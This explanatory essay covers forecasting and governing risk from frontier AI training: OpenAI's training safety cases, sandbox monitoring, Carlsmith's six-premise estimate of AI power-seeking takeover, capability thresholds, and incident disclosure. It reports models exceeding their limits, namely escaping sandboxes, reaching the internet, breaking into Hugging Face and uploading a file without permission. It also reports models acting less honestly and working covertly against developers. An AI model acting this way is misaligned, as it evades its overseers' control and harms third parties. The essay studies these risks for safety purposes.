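A test before release comes too late to prevent harm during training. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had already warned that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

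OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, therefore proposes that developers write structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

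OpenAI's guidelines cover how a company trains, contains and monitors a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as removing rewards for cheating and using versions of the model from the current run to look for holes in the sandbox. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should each have the power to veto a run. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

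Reviewing a run in stages also shortens the forecast. Suppose attempts to break out of the sandbox become between 1.5 and 2.5 times as common each week of a ten-week run. The upper limit of a one-week forecast is then about 1.7 times its lower limit. If the growth factor stays the same throughout, the upper limit of a ten-week forecast is about 165 times its lower limit (2.5¹⁰ ÷ 1.5¹⁰). With weekly reviews, the developer can measure the rate of attempts again each week instead of relying on the ten-week forecast.

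Even a staged review involves extrapolation. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A larger run may still produce behaviour that the smaller ones didn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that alignment is less certain during training, so the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. OpenAI also says that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

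Outsiders will check some of these arguments. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

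### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasts about models many years away can't rely on tests of a current version. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
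|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
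| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's possible future | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith's sensitivity tests produced results from about 1 to 40 percent, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the premises.

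Critics argue that such long chains tend to make the estimate too low. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product. Someone who never goes above 90 percent would give ten certain premises a joint probability of at most 35 percent (0.9¹⁰).

Forecasters also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, many safeguards have failed, and a forecaster who forgets this will underestimate the chance of worse damage. Raising the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises from 65 and 40 percent to 80 and 60 percent would raise the combined probability from 5.1 to 9.5 percent.

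A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, so Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

He answers the other objections by pointing out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admits this is weak reassurance because he was already used to the longer version. He also has doubts about the whole exercise, because very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and he discussed these questions mostly with people already worried about AI.

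The chain of premises makes the estimate easier to update. If the first two premises came true and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 9.9 percent, the product of the remaining four. But the later premises, about how the systems behave and whether people can stop them, would remain largely untested until the danger was close.

### Abilities are easier to forecast than behaviour

Developers can often anticipate the direction in which a model's abilities will change, because more training usually improves them. Anthropic had no precise forecast for Opus 4.1, but found its performance consistent with expectations. METR recommended making more such predictions in advance, so that developers would notice when a model surprised them.

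The speed of progress is harder to predict. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, safety arguments that depend on what models can't do will tend to stop holding sooner than experts expect. But benchmarks can overstate how useful models are in real work, so the finding doesn't show that experts are equally wrong about AI's effects on the world.

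It is uncertain even whether a new model's propensities will be better or worse than those of earlier models. Claude Opus 5 did less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, while GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor. Such changes depend on which behaviour the training rewarded, and Anthropic describes alignment as very sensitive to the details of the final training. A forecaster who knows only how much computing power a company will have in two years can make a reasonable guess about its models' abilities, but has little basis for predicting how often they will deceive users.

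### Keeping score

Forecasters can learn how accurate they are only if someone compares their predictions with what happened. OpenAI did this for failure rates in ChatGPT, but those forecasts covered a period of weeks and a model that already existed. Scoring a forecast of serious incidents across the industry requires a reliable count of those incidents, which companies don't yet provide.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI revealed six misalignment incidents in September 2026. In one, from October 2025, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. Anyone who scored a forecast for 2025 at the end of that year would have missed this incident, which was not yet public. OpenAI also noted that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misalignment, and published its own framework as a first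 step.

Late disclosure can make a forecast look too high when it was too low. If a forecaster predicts 10 incidents in a year, and companies have 15 but disclose only 5 by the end of the year, the forecast will look like twice the actual number. Better reporting can also make incidents appear to rise, so a forecaster has to specify which disclosures will count.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

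An early forecast gives developers time to act, but they can't check it until they can compare it with the behaviour of a real model. By then, they may have little time to respond. How much warning they need depends on the remedy.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reports. This was a fairly easy test, because the company already knew about the attack when it expanded the system. Thirty hours would be enough to stop a run, but not to rebuild insecure research systems, which OpenAI was still doing a month after it discovered the attack. Writing a law or agreeing on an international standard takes even longer, so governments have to start while the estimates are rough.

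Carlsmith offers numbers despite their instability because he thinks they communicate his views better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make disagreements more productive. A rough number can also be precise enough for a decision. If a delay would cost a developer $50 million and would certainly prevent a failure costing $10 billion, it is worth it when the chance of failure without the delay exceeds 0.5 percent. An estimate of 1 to 40 percent is therefore enough to justify the delay. If the delay cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 10 percent, and the same estimate would be too wide to show whether the delay was worth it.

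Anthropic did not quantify the risk in its pilot report, because it did not think anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a number. A developer in that position can instead require safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it extended its strictest monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

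Someone still has to judge risk when deciding where to set thresholds and which safeguards are sufficient. Thresholds also depend on a good measure of capability. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed shared limits that companies could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They favour basing the limits on both perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone.

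For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. A company could test this without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But a capability threshold can't detect a successor that is equally capable but less honest, as GPT-6.1 Astra might have been. A developer has to test the new model's behaviour to find that out, after already doing much of the training.
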